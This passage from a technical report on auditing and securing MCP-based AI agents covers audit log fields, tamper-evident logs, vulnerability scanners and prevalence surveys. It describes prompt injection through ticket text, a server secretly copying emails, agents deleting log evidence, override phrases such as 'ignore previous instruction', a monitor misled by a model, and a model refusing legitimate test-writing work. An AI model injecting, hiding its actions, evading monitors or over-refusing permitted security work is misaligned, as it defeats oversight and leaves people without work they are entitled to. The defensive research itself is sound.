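- Who approved the email? The host may have kept no record of the click, or a record of the click without the text on the screen.

An investigator would probably start by matching the five records by time, but this can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. If the worker had two tickets open, the agent may have properly looked up order 4417 for the other customer a few seconds earlier, and the mistake happened only when the model wrote the email.

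Mishra and Sharad give an example in which one agent takes five actions for one user in a document store and a chat service. The actions look like one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by service, and five when grouped by trace, and all three groupings fit the logs equally well. Mishra and Sharad prove that, in general, no later analysis can reliably recover which permission each action was carried out under unless something in the records links the action to that permission.

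### How the wrong name gets into the log

If the support agent, the nightly sales report and a developer making repairs share an administrator key, the database records the same login for all three. If the key belongs to the account of the developer who created it, the log may list that developer as the person who read order 4417.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case much like the shop's. A company's mail gateway shows that four emails with attachments left the agent's account, but the agent's own log lists only three. The agent may have sent the unlisted email by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have lost an entry. The account is shared, so a person may also have sent the email, and the gateway's record can't rule that out.

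Forwarded tokens cause a less obvious error. If the ticket server passes the worker's token on to another service, which MCP forbids, that service logs the worker's name and nothing about the ticket server. A compromised ticket server making the request without the worker's involvement would produce the same precise-looking entry.

A log entry needs to name the person who made the request and every program that acted for them. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, requires each entry to list the whole chain from the original requester down, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority used and the checks applied. A summary such as "the agent decided X" would not show whether someone delegated the decision to the agent or the agent made it on its own.

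People outside the company have even less information. The shop's customer at least knows where to complain, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how someone harmed by an unknown agent can't trace it to its operator without the model provider's logs.

### The fields that would settle it

Each unanswered question about the email points to something the shop's systems should have recorded.

| Field | What it would settle |
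|---|---|
| A request identifier shared by all the systems | Whether the lookup of order 4417 belonged to this ticket |
| The worker's identity and the agent's | Who started the task and which program acted |
| A reference to the text the model had read | Whether the ticket contained hidden instructions |
| The exact arguments of each call | Whether the model asked for order 4471 or 4417 |
| The tool's version, with a hash of its code and description where possible | Whether the tool had changed since approval |
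| The approval, tied to a recipient and a text | Whether the worker approved this email or a different one |
| A hash of each result | Whether the model read what the server returned |

These fields make the investigation fairly mechanical. If the agent requested order 4471 and received order 4417, the fault is in the orders server or the database. If the agent requested 4417, the next step is to read the ticket. The result hash helps only if the server and the host each record one, so that investigators can compare the two.

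*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping full documents in a separate store and putting their hashes in the log. An investigator can then check a stored copy against its hash, unless someone has deleted the copy.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no log entry contains, no number of entries can show whether the agent obeyed it. For example, the shop might require every reply to go to the address on the customer's account. If the log leaves out recipients, an auditor can't use it to tell whether the agent complied. According to Zhao and colleagues, a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard for agent authorization has this gap, because its seven minimum audit fields include the action but not arguments such as the recipient.

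Logs should also record failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log includes both steps, but not that a policy check blocked the first version of the email and a person then approved a modified one. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

A log entry showing that a user confirmed an action may not show that the action was authorized. In Zhao and colleagues' case, company policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each email before it is sent. For one email, the agent's chat interface recorded that the user had confirmed, but the company's authorization server had no approval covering that email. Assuming the server's log was complete, the email broke the policy, whatever the user meant by clicking. The draft standard also states that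 such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

The shop should also compare the approved email with the one the email service delivered. That comparison would have exposed the hidden recipient postmark-mcp added, if the delivery log listed blind copies. No log can show whether the worker read the email before approving it.

### The NSA's findings and MCP's July revision

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA says that "many" MCP implementations keep a minimal log or none. It doesn't say how many it examined, so this is a judgement rather than a measured rate. It attributes the problem partly to the MCP specification, which gives basic advice and leaves implementers to define their own audit requirements. The NSA warns that missing logs make it harder to respond to incidents and hold anyone accountable, especially where several customers share a service.

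The NSA recommends logging every tool call and model call with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also recommends sending these logs to the organisation's security monitoring, so that staff notice an unexpected tool call or a run of failed logins as it happens. The NSA doesn't include the approval or the tool's version in its list of fields to log, although it separately advises organisations to keep an inventory of versions.

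MCP's July revision deprecated the logging feature, which let a server send log messages to the client. Auditors lose little, because the messages contained whatever the server's developer chose to send. Jaiswal explains that the feature duplicated more capable tools. Local servers can write to standard error, a separate output channel that every process has. For structured records, developers can use OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting traces and other measurements from software. The deprecated feature will keep working until at least July 2027.

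The revision's support for tracing is more relevant to the misdirected email. A host can give a task a trace identifier and pass it along with each tool call, and the server can pass it on to the database. In the release candidate announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) fixed the names of the three fields that carry this information. Some tools already passed trace information this way, but agreed names let products from different companies link their records into a single tree. The shop could then see which ticket the lookup of order 4417 belonged to.

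Using a shared identifier to trace a task across systems would work only if every system took part. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists the tracing fields as a documented convention among its minor changes, so a server that drops them can still conform to the protocol. The identifier also can't verify who the caller is, because the caller supplies it and a faulty or hostile program could copy one from another task.

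Mishra and Sharad argue that a trace links actions that caused one another, but one permission can cover several traces. If the agent waits two days for a customer's answer, it may well start a new trace when it resumes, even though it is still working on the same ticket for the same person. Their solution is a gateway that attaches a permission identifier to every call, records which permissions came from which, and marks a call "unknown" if the identifier is missing. Like any gateway, it does not record calls that bypass it.

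OpenTelemetry also has conventions for AI agents, which give standard names to model calls, agent steps and tool calls. In 2025 the project still classed them as in development, so the names could change. Finishing the conventions would solve only part of the problem. Mishra and Sharad note that OpenTelemetry can carry a permission identifier but doesn't define who may create one or how a second agent inherits it. Wang and colleagues add that the same field may mean different things in two records that share a format.

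### How complete real agent records are

Few measurements exist, and the most detailed concern coding agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether 16 open-source agent frameworks, including one from LangChain, kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 did not. A language model reviewed the frameworks and had to quote the code behind each verdict. A second company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found that no framework passed.

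The researchers then ran five of the frameworks on 14 programming tasks while keeping their own record of everything that passed between framework and model. SWE-agent's logs omitted tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SWE-agent accepts only one call at a time, so when the model sent several together, the framework rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The entries it did save were accurate, and nothing in the log showed that others were missing.

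Such gaps were uncommon. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader with only the saved record could not tell which ones were misleading.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies of agent logs. The logging systems in these studies usually capture inputs, outputs and timing. Fewer capture permissions or the links between components, which developers have to add because a program can't simply observe them. The systems are mostly research designs, so the survey provides little evidence about what companies have installed.

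*AgentLogs* (2026) comes closer to everyday use because it collects logs from coding agents that developers ran on GitHub's cloud service. The logs include prompts, reasoning and more than 28 million tool calls. But the events on a project's timeline aren't linked to particular agent sessions or log entries, so it can be hard to tell which session led to which event.

Official audit logs can have gaps as well. In August 2025 a security researcher disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a company's file without the audit log showing that it had accessed the file. Microsoft fixed the flaw but issued no CVE and did not notify customers, on the grounds that the fix reached them automatically. Customers had nothing to install, but companies that had already relied on the log, for example to establish what a departing employee had read, needed to be told that it might be incomplete.

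### Tamper-evident logs and their blind spot

Much of the 2026 research is on making logs tamper-evident, usually with a hash chain, so that later changes can be detected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype in which each entry contains a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash. To find edited entries, a checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch.

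This takes very little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each call against a policy and signs the record. That delay is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to reply.

One weakness of a hash chain is that whoever controls the entire log can rewrite it and recalculate every hash. The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash where the operator can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests locked storage or a public log, while *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) use a blockchain.

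A chain's other weakness is that it protects only what the software wrote. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent a hash-chained log and made it record 28 runs falsely. The log omitted a reply from the model in half of the runs and included an invented sentence in the rest, yet the chain verified every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures and outside copies of the hash can't fix this, because an action that never entered the log leaves all of them unchanged.

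Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, their best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a separate record worked much better. The researchers tested this on runs with a model they had not used before, with the rules fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about invented or altered text in 84 clean records. The separate record covers both the model's messages and the programs that the agent starts. In one test, the framework gave the model a false result and wrote the same result in its log, so the log matched the model's messages. The record of running programs revealed the false result in all 11 cases. The runs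 were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and a support agent that works for days might be harder to follow.

The shop's email service and database already keep separate logs that the agent doesn't write. If the shop compared the agent's log with the email service's every day, it would need to explain any email that appeared in only one of them. Zhao and colleagues recommend such routine comparisons, and point out that disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approves every email, but to support that claim, the shop needs a record that would have caught any exception.

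Legal duties to keep logs don't go this far. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. The duty applies to the first group of high-risk systems from December 2027, and an agent that answers questions about parcels may well not be covered.

### Secrets, personal data and logs within the agent's reach

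A record detailed enough to explain the misdirected email would contain the customer's ticket, the other customer's address and the text of the reply. If the tools' arguments include passwords or tokens, the log would contain those too. Someone who broke into the log could then steal data that access rules protect elsewhere. Deleting entries to protect privacy would break a hash chain.

*aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by computing the chain from hashes of the content, so the shop can erase old content and still verify the chain. Hashes protect short values only weakly unless the system mixes in a secret key, because anyone who knows that a hash stands for a four-digit order number can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. Credentials are simpler to handle. An investigator needs to know which token the agent used but never needs the token itself, so the software can log a label instead.

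Mishra and Sharad avoid most of the problem by logging no prompts or message contents. Their gateway would show that an email left the shop under a certain worker's permission and which order record the agent had read. It couldn't show whether the ticket contained hidden instructions, and they don't claim it could. A shop that wants to investigate prompt injection has to keep the text for at least a while and limit access to a few people.

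The agent must not be able to edit the log. A local agent's tools may run with the worker's own access to files, so a hostile ticket could lead the agent to leak an order and delete the evidence in the same run. It is safer to send each entry immediately to another machine, using a credential that can add entries but not change them. In their strictest tests, Dai and colleagues also blocked every network route except the one through their recorder.

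If the log is gone, an auditor has little to replace it with. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. After the researchers removed the agents' names from the text, the method identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

### A model's account of its own actions

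Many traces include the model's reasoning, but this is also generated text, and it does not establish why the model made a call. For example, the sentence "The customer asked about order 4417" in a trace suggests a simple misreading, but the model could have written it whether two swapped digits or an instruction in the ticket had led to the request. Asking the model afterwards is worse, since it would have to construct an answer from the same records the investigator has.

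Some logging tools fill in reasoning that the model never wrote. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, that reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help a developer find a bug, but in an audit log it would need to be clearly labeled as a guess.

Readers also tend to give an agent's words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to investigate agent runs and identify which of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own statements. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Anthropic's monitor made a related mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

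An experiment would give the shop better evidence than an explanation. The shop can run the same model several times on the full text it originally read, then several times with the suspicious sentence removed from the ticket. If the agent looks up order 4417 only when the sentence is present, the sentence probably caused the request. The shop can do this only if it kept the full text and the provider still offers that version of the model.

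## How developers and researchers find the weaknesses

Rerunning a model can help explain a misdirected email after it has been sent. To find flaws before they do harm, developers and researchers read the code, test it with hostile inputs, or compare two accounts of the same event.

### Reading backwards from a dangerous function

Earlier researchers had studied LangChain's tools and integrations but published few findings about its core library. The Cyata researcher who found CVE-2025-68664 started by searching the core library for sinks, which are functions that could do damage if an attacker controlled their input. The researcher then worked back from each sink to see how outside data might reach it. The code that rebuilds saved objects was an obvious candidate.

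The researcher first found that LangChain would send secrets to an outside server if its loader received a hostile recipe, but had no way to get such a recipe in. The saving code turned out to provide a way, because it didn't escape the reserved key. This omission had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, partly, the researcher thinks, because a missing line is much harder to spot than a wrong one, especially for someone auditing the loader.

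To confirm the flaw, the researcher traced which outside data LangChain saves, when it loads that data again and what the rebuilt objects can do. Reading code this way can find mistakes that no existing rule describes, but it is slow and depends on hunches. The researcher suspected there was a more direct way to run code, could not find one, and asked readers for leads.

### Tracing data automatically and confirming the result

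Software can do similar tracing across thousands of projects. Taint analysis marks data from outside as tainted and follows it through the code to see whether it reaches a sink without a suitable check. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 39,884 repositories of MCP servers, looking for command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal.

A suspect path through the code may not be exploitable in practice, because the model might never send a value that exploits it. To test this, VIPER-MCP has a language model write plain-English requests that could lead an agent to call the suspect tool with a malicious value. VIPER-MCP then runs the agent, records whether the value reaches the sink, and revises the request if it doesn't. It confirms a flaw only if the attempt has a visible effect. VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE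 numbers when the paper was published.

One weakness was in lanhu-mcp, a server that manages project messages. One of its tools took a project number from a web address and used it in a file path. The developer expected digits but never checked for them. An early attempt to exploit this failed because the agent replaced the unusual value with an ordinary number. By the fifth round the value got through, and the agent displayed a file it should not have been able to read. A tester who tried only once could easily have concluded that the tool was safe.

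VIPER-MCP doesn't cover SQL injection or faulty logins. It also depends on a model that will write and judge test requests. When the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this, it refused so often that they confirmed almost no vulnerabilities.

A failed confirmation is weak evidence that a flaw is absent. *ToFu* reports a run of VIPER-MCP on directus-mcp in which VIPER-MCP's code analysis found a suspicious path, but its agent tested the tool with a harmless public web address and confirmed nothing. *ToFu* found a request forgery flaw in the same server.

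### Fuzzing tools against their own descriptions

*ToFu* leaves out the agent and sends hostile values straight to the tool. It assumes that an attacker may be able to influence any argument, so it treats persuading the model as a separate problem. The technique, called fuzzing, uses software to run a program many times with varied inputs and watch for failures.

Ordinary fuzzers mostly watch for crashes, but a tool that opens a forbidden file usually returns normally. *ToFu* defines what counts as a failure for each tool by having a language model read the tool's description and choose suitable checks from a fixed collection of 74, such as whether file access stays inside a folder. The model also suggests starting inputs, but ordinary code decides whether a check has failed.

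The description of one screenshot tool listed its input as a webpage address, but the server checked only that the address was well formed. When *ToFu* supplied the address of a file on the server's disk, the tool returned a picture of the file and reported success. The researchers repeated the call by hand to confirm the result.

When run on 273 servers, *ToFu* flagged 508 candidate flaws. Reviewers checked them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 flaws in 118 servers.

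| Type of flaw | Number | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns hostile input unescaped, which is dangerous if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Writes input to a log in a way that can forge entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts addresses that should be off limits |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Includes sensitive data in what it sends |
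| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of the input as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to clean up after itself |

The flaws in the table are less alarming overall than the total of 253 may suggest, because 68% are reflected output or log injection, and neither normally lets an outsider take over a machine. A forged log entry could still mislead the shop's investigation of a misdirected email.

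*ToFu* can only test servers that run. Many servers need an account with an outside service, and the researchers had no such accounts. About 63% of the servers that other methods flagged but *ToFu* did not either failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before it reached the tool's own logic. *ToFu* also tests one call at a time, so it would miss an attack like Cyata's, which combined the Git and Filesystem servers.

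The results also depend partly on chance. Three runs with the same settings each produced about 430 candidates before manual review, but only 342 appeared in all three. Fuzzing can also damage the tester's system. During the study, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started processes without limit, so the researchers recommend running such tests in a sandbox.

### Checking a server before installing it

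A user can also check a server's code and descriptions without running it. MCPInspect, the tool built for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, first checks whether the link in the server's registry listing works, whether the GitHub account behind it still exists and whether the repository has any content. If these checks pass, it downloads the code and runs Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns. It then identifies which of the server's tools contain the matches.

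One match was in a charting tool that passed the model's chart specification to a function that runs text as code. The researchers checked 41 flagged servers by hand and confirmed a flaw if an argument reached the dangerous function without validation. They rejected four, which gives a precision of 90% but doesn't show how many flawed servers MCPInspect missed. MCPInspect can't yet read tools that a server registers in a loop, so it could miss flaws in them.

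MCPInspect also searches tool descriptions for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and for labels meant to catch a model's attention. It flagged 18 servers, most of them built as demonstrations. An exception was an email tool whose description included an instruction, labelled "Important", to call a second tool afterwards, apparently an honest attempt to guide the model. A word search can't distinguish honest instructions from malicious ones, and an attacker could avoid it by rewording an instruction.

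MCPInspect examines code and descriptions separately, so it would miss a tool that does something its description leaves out. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that uses a language model to judge whether the two agree. Because models' answers tend to follow the way a question is phrased, the checker also prompts for signs of a mismatch, then uses a further prompt to settle any conflict between the answers.

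The checker found a mismatch between description and code in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. Most commonly, the description overstated what the code could do, often because the writing was careless or outdated. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the code, but only sometimes a security flaw. The method could plausibly have caught postmark-mcp's hidden copies, but only if someone had rerun it on version 1.0.16. It can't check a remote server whose operator keeps the code private.

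### Testing a live server as a web service

A tester without the code can still test an MCP server by sending it requests. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, free teaching material from the web-testing software company PortSwigger, treats an MCP server as an ordinary web API. The server accepts requests from any client, so the tester can bypass the model and call the server's tools directly.

One of PortSwigger's examples is a server that hides a tool from some users but doesn't stop them from calling it. In the shop, a refund tool might be missing from a junior worker's list but still work for anyone who knew its name. A normal session with an agent might never reveal this, because the model chooses tools from the list it receives.

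Another example is a server that accepts a session ID as proof of who the user is. MCP's July revision removed sessions, so the closest test on a newer server is to send another customer's handle, such as a basket number, and see whether the server refuses it.

PortSwigger's *MCP Server Scanner* automates many such checks, including searches for hidden functions and ways around a login. The security consultancy TrustedSec says it regularly tests MCP integrations indirectly, through its clients' AI applications. This reproduces a user's experience, but if the model doesn't make a call, the tester doesn't learn whether the server would have accepted it.

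Testers often need two accounts to find permission flaws. *MCP Bug Hunting*, a practitioner's guide, summarises a case from the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd. A company's web application checked whether a user had permission to open the inbox and contacts, but its MCP server didn't. The researcher wrote a recognisable message from an administrator's account, then searched for it through the MCP server from an account with neither permission. The server returned the message, along with every other conversation in the organisation.

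The marker made the result hard to dispute, because the second account had no legitimate way to see it. The shop could run the same test with two support workers or two customers' orders. This test would find only the gaps somebody thought to test, and wouldn't reveal a server that behaves correctly towards the caller while copying data elsewhere.

According to Tenable's *AI Security*, old web flaws are returning because MCP developers generally focus more on connecting the model than on the underlying API. That would explain why ordinary web tests find so many weaknesses, though Tenable promotes its own web scanner in the same article.

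### Going back to an earlier fix

Researchers can learn from a published fix what mistake a development team has already made. Langflow's developers fixed CVE-2025-3248 by adding a login check to the affected endpoint. In a HackerNoon account, the person who found CVE-2026-33017 describes discovering the same kind of flaw at another endpoint, where outside code reached the same Python function. Another login check would not have worked, because this endpoint has to serve visitors who have no account.

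Looking for repeats of a known mistake is quick because the researcher already knows which function to search for, but it won't find unfamiliar mistakes. It also doesn't test whether the original fix works, which requires trying the old attack and variations on it.

Markdownify, a server that converts documents and webpages to Markdown, shows the value of the second check. Its webpage tool could fetch internal addresses, so a contributor added a filter to block them. A user then pointed out that the filter was minimal and could be bypassed in known ways. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 41 MCP server fixes it examined left the flaw exploitable. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code across three files, so a reviewer who reads only the line named in an advisory may miss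 part of the problem.

### Comparing two accounts of the same call

Builders can find other faults by watching an agent's traffic. Li and Gao, who built MCPInspect, compared OpenAI's log of the model's requests with what the host application then did. They connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. According to the log, the model had chosen the second server's tool, but the reply came from the first server because Cursor had called the wrong tool.

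Neither server had a flaw that a code scan could have found, and the email was sent successfully. The researchers found the mistake only by comparing the two records. Dai and colleagues likewise compared SWE-agent's logs with a separate recording and discovered that the logs omitted tool calls.

Li and Gao also found that all four hosts they tested would try to call a tool that no longer existed if the model took its name from earlier in the conversation. They ran each experiment five times with each combination of host and model, which was enough to show that the fault occurs, but they don't claim to have measured how often it would affect users.

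This method needs logs from both sides. It also needs someone who knows what the correct outcome would have been, because the two logs would have matched if the model itself had picked the wrong email server.

### AI models as finders

Some researchers have used AI models for the whole search. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* describes how Trend Micro had an agent based on Google's Gemini look for flaws in more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers. The agent reported 17,558 flaws, and more than 15,000 remained after Trend Micro asked the same model to remove its own mistakes.

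The researchers then drew a random sample of 2,287 reports and gave them to a second agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People reviewed those and confirmed 93, about 4% of the sample. They didn't review the reports the second agent discarded, so they may have missed some real flaws.

The most common error was ignoring context. An agent might report an SQL injection that let a caller change a database when the server already allowed the caller to change it. In 17% of cases, the second agent also reported missing logins, which the researchers had explicitly told it to disregard.

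These results apply to particular models and prompts, and newer models may do much better. The *ToFu* researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 review each tool once. It flagged 119 of the 273 servers, including 71 that *ToFu* had also flagged. Some of Claude's other findings were in a server for the Sitecore publishing system, where nearly every tool failed under *ToFu* because the researchers had no login. Claude could read the code without a login, but without a working system nobody could confirm those findings by running the tools.

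AI models have found serious flaws in general software. According to Blake Crosley, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find a remotely exploitable, 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel. The same work produced 22 CVEs from 122 inputs that crashed Firefox. OpenClawAI, a site that covers AI agents, reports that Cloudflare used an AI coding agent to find CVE-2026-22813, a remote code execution flaw with a severity score of 9.4.

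Unlike Trend Micro, Carlini built the programs with a checker that stops them when they misuse memory, which could automatically confirm many of the possible bugs the model reported. But a tool server doesn't crash when it returns the wrong customer's order. To get similar confirmation, a developer has to specify what the tool must never do, as *ToFu*'s checks do, or plant a marker that a particular account should never see.

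### From a private report to a public CVE

Once researchers confirm a flaw, most try to follow coordinated disclosure. They report it privately to the maintainers, and both sides keep it secret while the maintainers write a patch. When this embargo ends, the maintainers release the patch and an advisory with a CVE number.

The disclosure of the langchain-core flaw went smoothly. Cyata's researcher reported it on 4 December 2025 through Huntr, a bug-bounty platform. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the report the next day and published the advisory and CVE on 24 December, with patched versions available. The report also led to an advisory for LangChain's JavaScript version. Cyata held back a working attack to give users time to upgrade, although Huntr was due to release the details automatically a few months later.

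LangChain paid a bounty of $4,000, though its previous awards had never exceeded $125. Publicity is often worth more than the bounty to a security company. Cyata's article ends with a long description of how its product helps companies find and control their agents, and Trend Micro, OX Security and Tenable also sell protection against the kinds of flaw they publicise. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with their claims about how many companies are at risk. It matters less for the flaw itself when the maintainers have confirmed it and published a fix, as LangChain's did. Academic researchers have an interest too, since a high count of new CVEs makes a paper look more important.

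### Where disclosure breaks down

Coordinated disclosure needs a maintainer who responds. Li and Gao found access tokens in public listings but could not find contact details for several of the servers' owners. They sent a list to the registry, mcp.so, and received no reply. When they checked again, they found only one token, which had expired. Even a maintainer who responds may not fix the problem, as the archived SQLite reference server shows.

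Even active projects can be slow to fix flaws. Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw, and those still unfixed when the study ended had been public for 92.3 days on average. Both counts start from the first public report, so attackers could have read about the flaws during that time. The researchers found 18 of the 53 flaws only in GitHub issues, which are normally public, so reporting a flaw there first usually gives maintainers no time to fix it before it is disclosed.

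Maintainers may also reply that the software is working as intended. Cursor acknowledged that its software had called the wrong email tool but classed this as a functional issue. Someone who gets such a reply can drop the matter, build a stronger demonstration (as Cyata did with the Git server), or publish without a fix (as OX Security did with local server launches).

The same launch flaw existed in many products, and their makers worked on different schedules. OX Security tried to protect the products that weren't ready by withholding their names. Its advisory lists one as "Undisclosed 3", which has no CVE number and is vulnerable in every version. But OX still disclosed that the flaw is in the product's form for adding MCP servers, and attackers can learn what to look for from the named products. Waiting for the slowest company would have left users of the other products uninformed for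 longer.

Publishing a flaw also gives attackers a chance to exploit it before users upgrade. Attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017 in Langflow within 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. They had no published attack to copy and built theirs from the advisory's description. Exploiting the flaw took only a single web request.

Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports an even shorter interval for PraisonAI, a framework for running several agents together. Someone scanned for the flaw CVE-2026-44338 three hours and 44 minutes after it was disclosed. The article's heading calls this exploitation, but a scan only shows that someone was looking for vulnerable servers.

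A vaguer advisory would slow attackers a little, but users need to know which versions and features are affected to judge how urgently to upgrade. In open-source projects, attackers can also compare the code before and after the patch. If the shop ran Langflow on a public address and checked for security notices once a week, it could have been up to six days too late.

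## How common the weaknesses are

A confirmed flaw shows that one server is unsafe. If the shop wants to add a currency converter from a public registry, it needs to know what share of such servers have a serious flaw. Published estimates vary widely, from 0.18% to 70% for command injection alone, partly because researchers examined different sets of servers and partly because scanners raise many false alarms.

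### What each survey counted

Registry listings, code repositories and running servers are different things. Several listings can lead to one repository, and the code in it may not be running anywhere. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects on six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 but analysed only the 583 with at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, found flaws in 42 servers. That is 7.2% of the 583 analysed, not of the 1,899 given in the paper's abstract.

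Li and Gao collected 67,057 listings from six registries in mid-2025 and found 833 vulnerable servers. All 833 came from four of the registries, where MCPInspect could extract tools from about 31,000 listings. The 833 are 1.2% of all the listings collected but 2.7% of those MCPInspect examined. Some listings pointed to the same repository, so a few servers may have been counted more than once.

Kraishan's census was meant to cover the whole official MCP registry, and it also measured how often entries change. Of the 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, 17,190 had a usable GitHub address, and Kraishan could download code for 14,353. Most of the failed downloads were for repositories that no longer existed. Kraishan then scanned up to 40 files per repository for 31 text patterns representing eight types of weakness, but did not run any of the servers.

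Padilla tested live servers instead. In July 2026, Padilla gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including registries and internet-wide scans, and sent each an opening MCP message to see whether a tool server answered. Over four runs in ten days, 640 different servers answered. Padilla sent 414 of them a mix of ordinary and hostile requests, and reported 68 flaws to maintainers after checking them by hand.

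| Survey | Date of data | Collected | Examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | March 2025 | 1,899 repositories | 583 | 42 with a flaw (7.2%) |
| Li and Gao | June and July 2025 | 67,057 listings | About 31,000 | 833 vulnerable (2.7%) |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 live servers | 414 | 68 reportable flaws |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | 21,643 registry entries | 14,353 | 2,183 with at least one finding (15.2%) |

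Padilla's result has no percentage because one server can have several flaws, so 68 flaws in 414 servers doesn't mean that 16% of the servers were vulnerable.

The table also can't show whether servers became more or less safe between 2025 and 2026. Kraishan warns that such differences may come from the detectors as much as from the servers. For example, Hasan and colleagues found exposed passwords and keys in 3.6% of servers, while the nearest category in the census covers 0.69%. The popular repositories Hasan and colleagues studied included large applications that had added MCP as an extra feature. In the five projects with the most flaws, 85% of the flaws were in deployment files.

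### Precision and the census's correction

A scanner's precision is the share of its findings that are real. If it flags 100 servers and 70 of them have the flaw, its precision is 70%. Precision doesn't measure how many flaws the scanner missed.

Kraishan measured precision separately for seven of the eight types of weakness; the scanner found no cases of the eighth, tool poisoning. One rater checked 42 findings of each type (294 in total) and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The rater followed written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. No second person repeated the checks, so it is unclear how often another rater would have disagreed.

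Kraishan then corrected each count with a simple formula:

corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision

The most common type was unauthenticated exposure, meaning code that accepts connections from any network, turns authentication off or lets any website send requests. The scanner flagged it in 1,373 of 14,353 servers, or 9.57%. The rater judged 30 of the 42 sampled findings to be real, so the corrected share is 9.57% × 30/42 = 6.83%.

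The estimate for command injection fell much more after correction. The scanner flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%, but only 7 of the 42 sampled findings were real. The corrected share is 1.06% × 7/42 = 0.18%, or about 25 servers.

| Type of weakness | Servers flagged | Share flagged | Real findings in sample | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
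| Dependency without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked web requests | 191 | 1.33% | 30 of 42 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Poorly protected secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 98 | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | None to check | None |

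Precision differs because some weaknesses can be identified from a single line of code, while others depend on the code around it. A line that turns authentication off is strong evidence by itself. A line that starts a shell is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the command, which depends on code that may be several functions away. A harmless line that always runs the same command can look almost identical. A text pattern can't follow data between functions, which VIPER-MCP does with taint analysis.

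Before correction, 11.14% of servers had at least one high-severity finding. Few servers had more than one type of weakness, so Kraishan could combine the corrected shares for exposure, command injection and token passthrough into an estimate of roughly 7.6%, nearly all of it from exposure.

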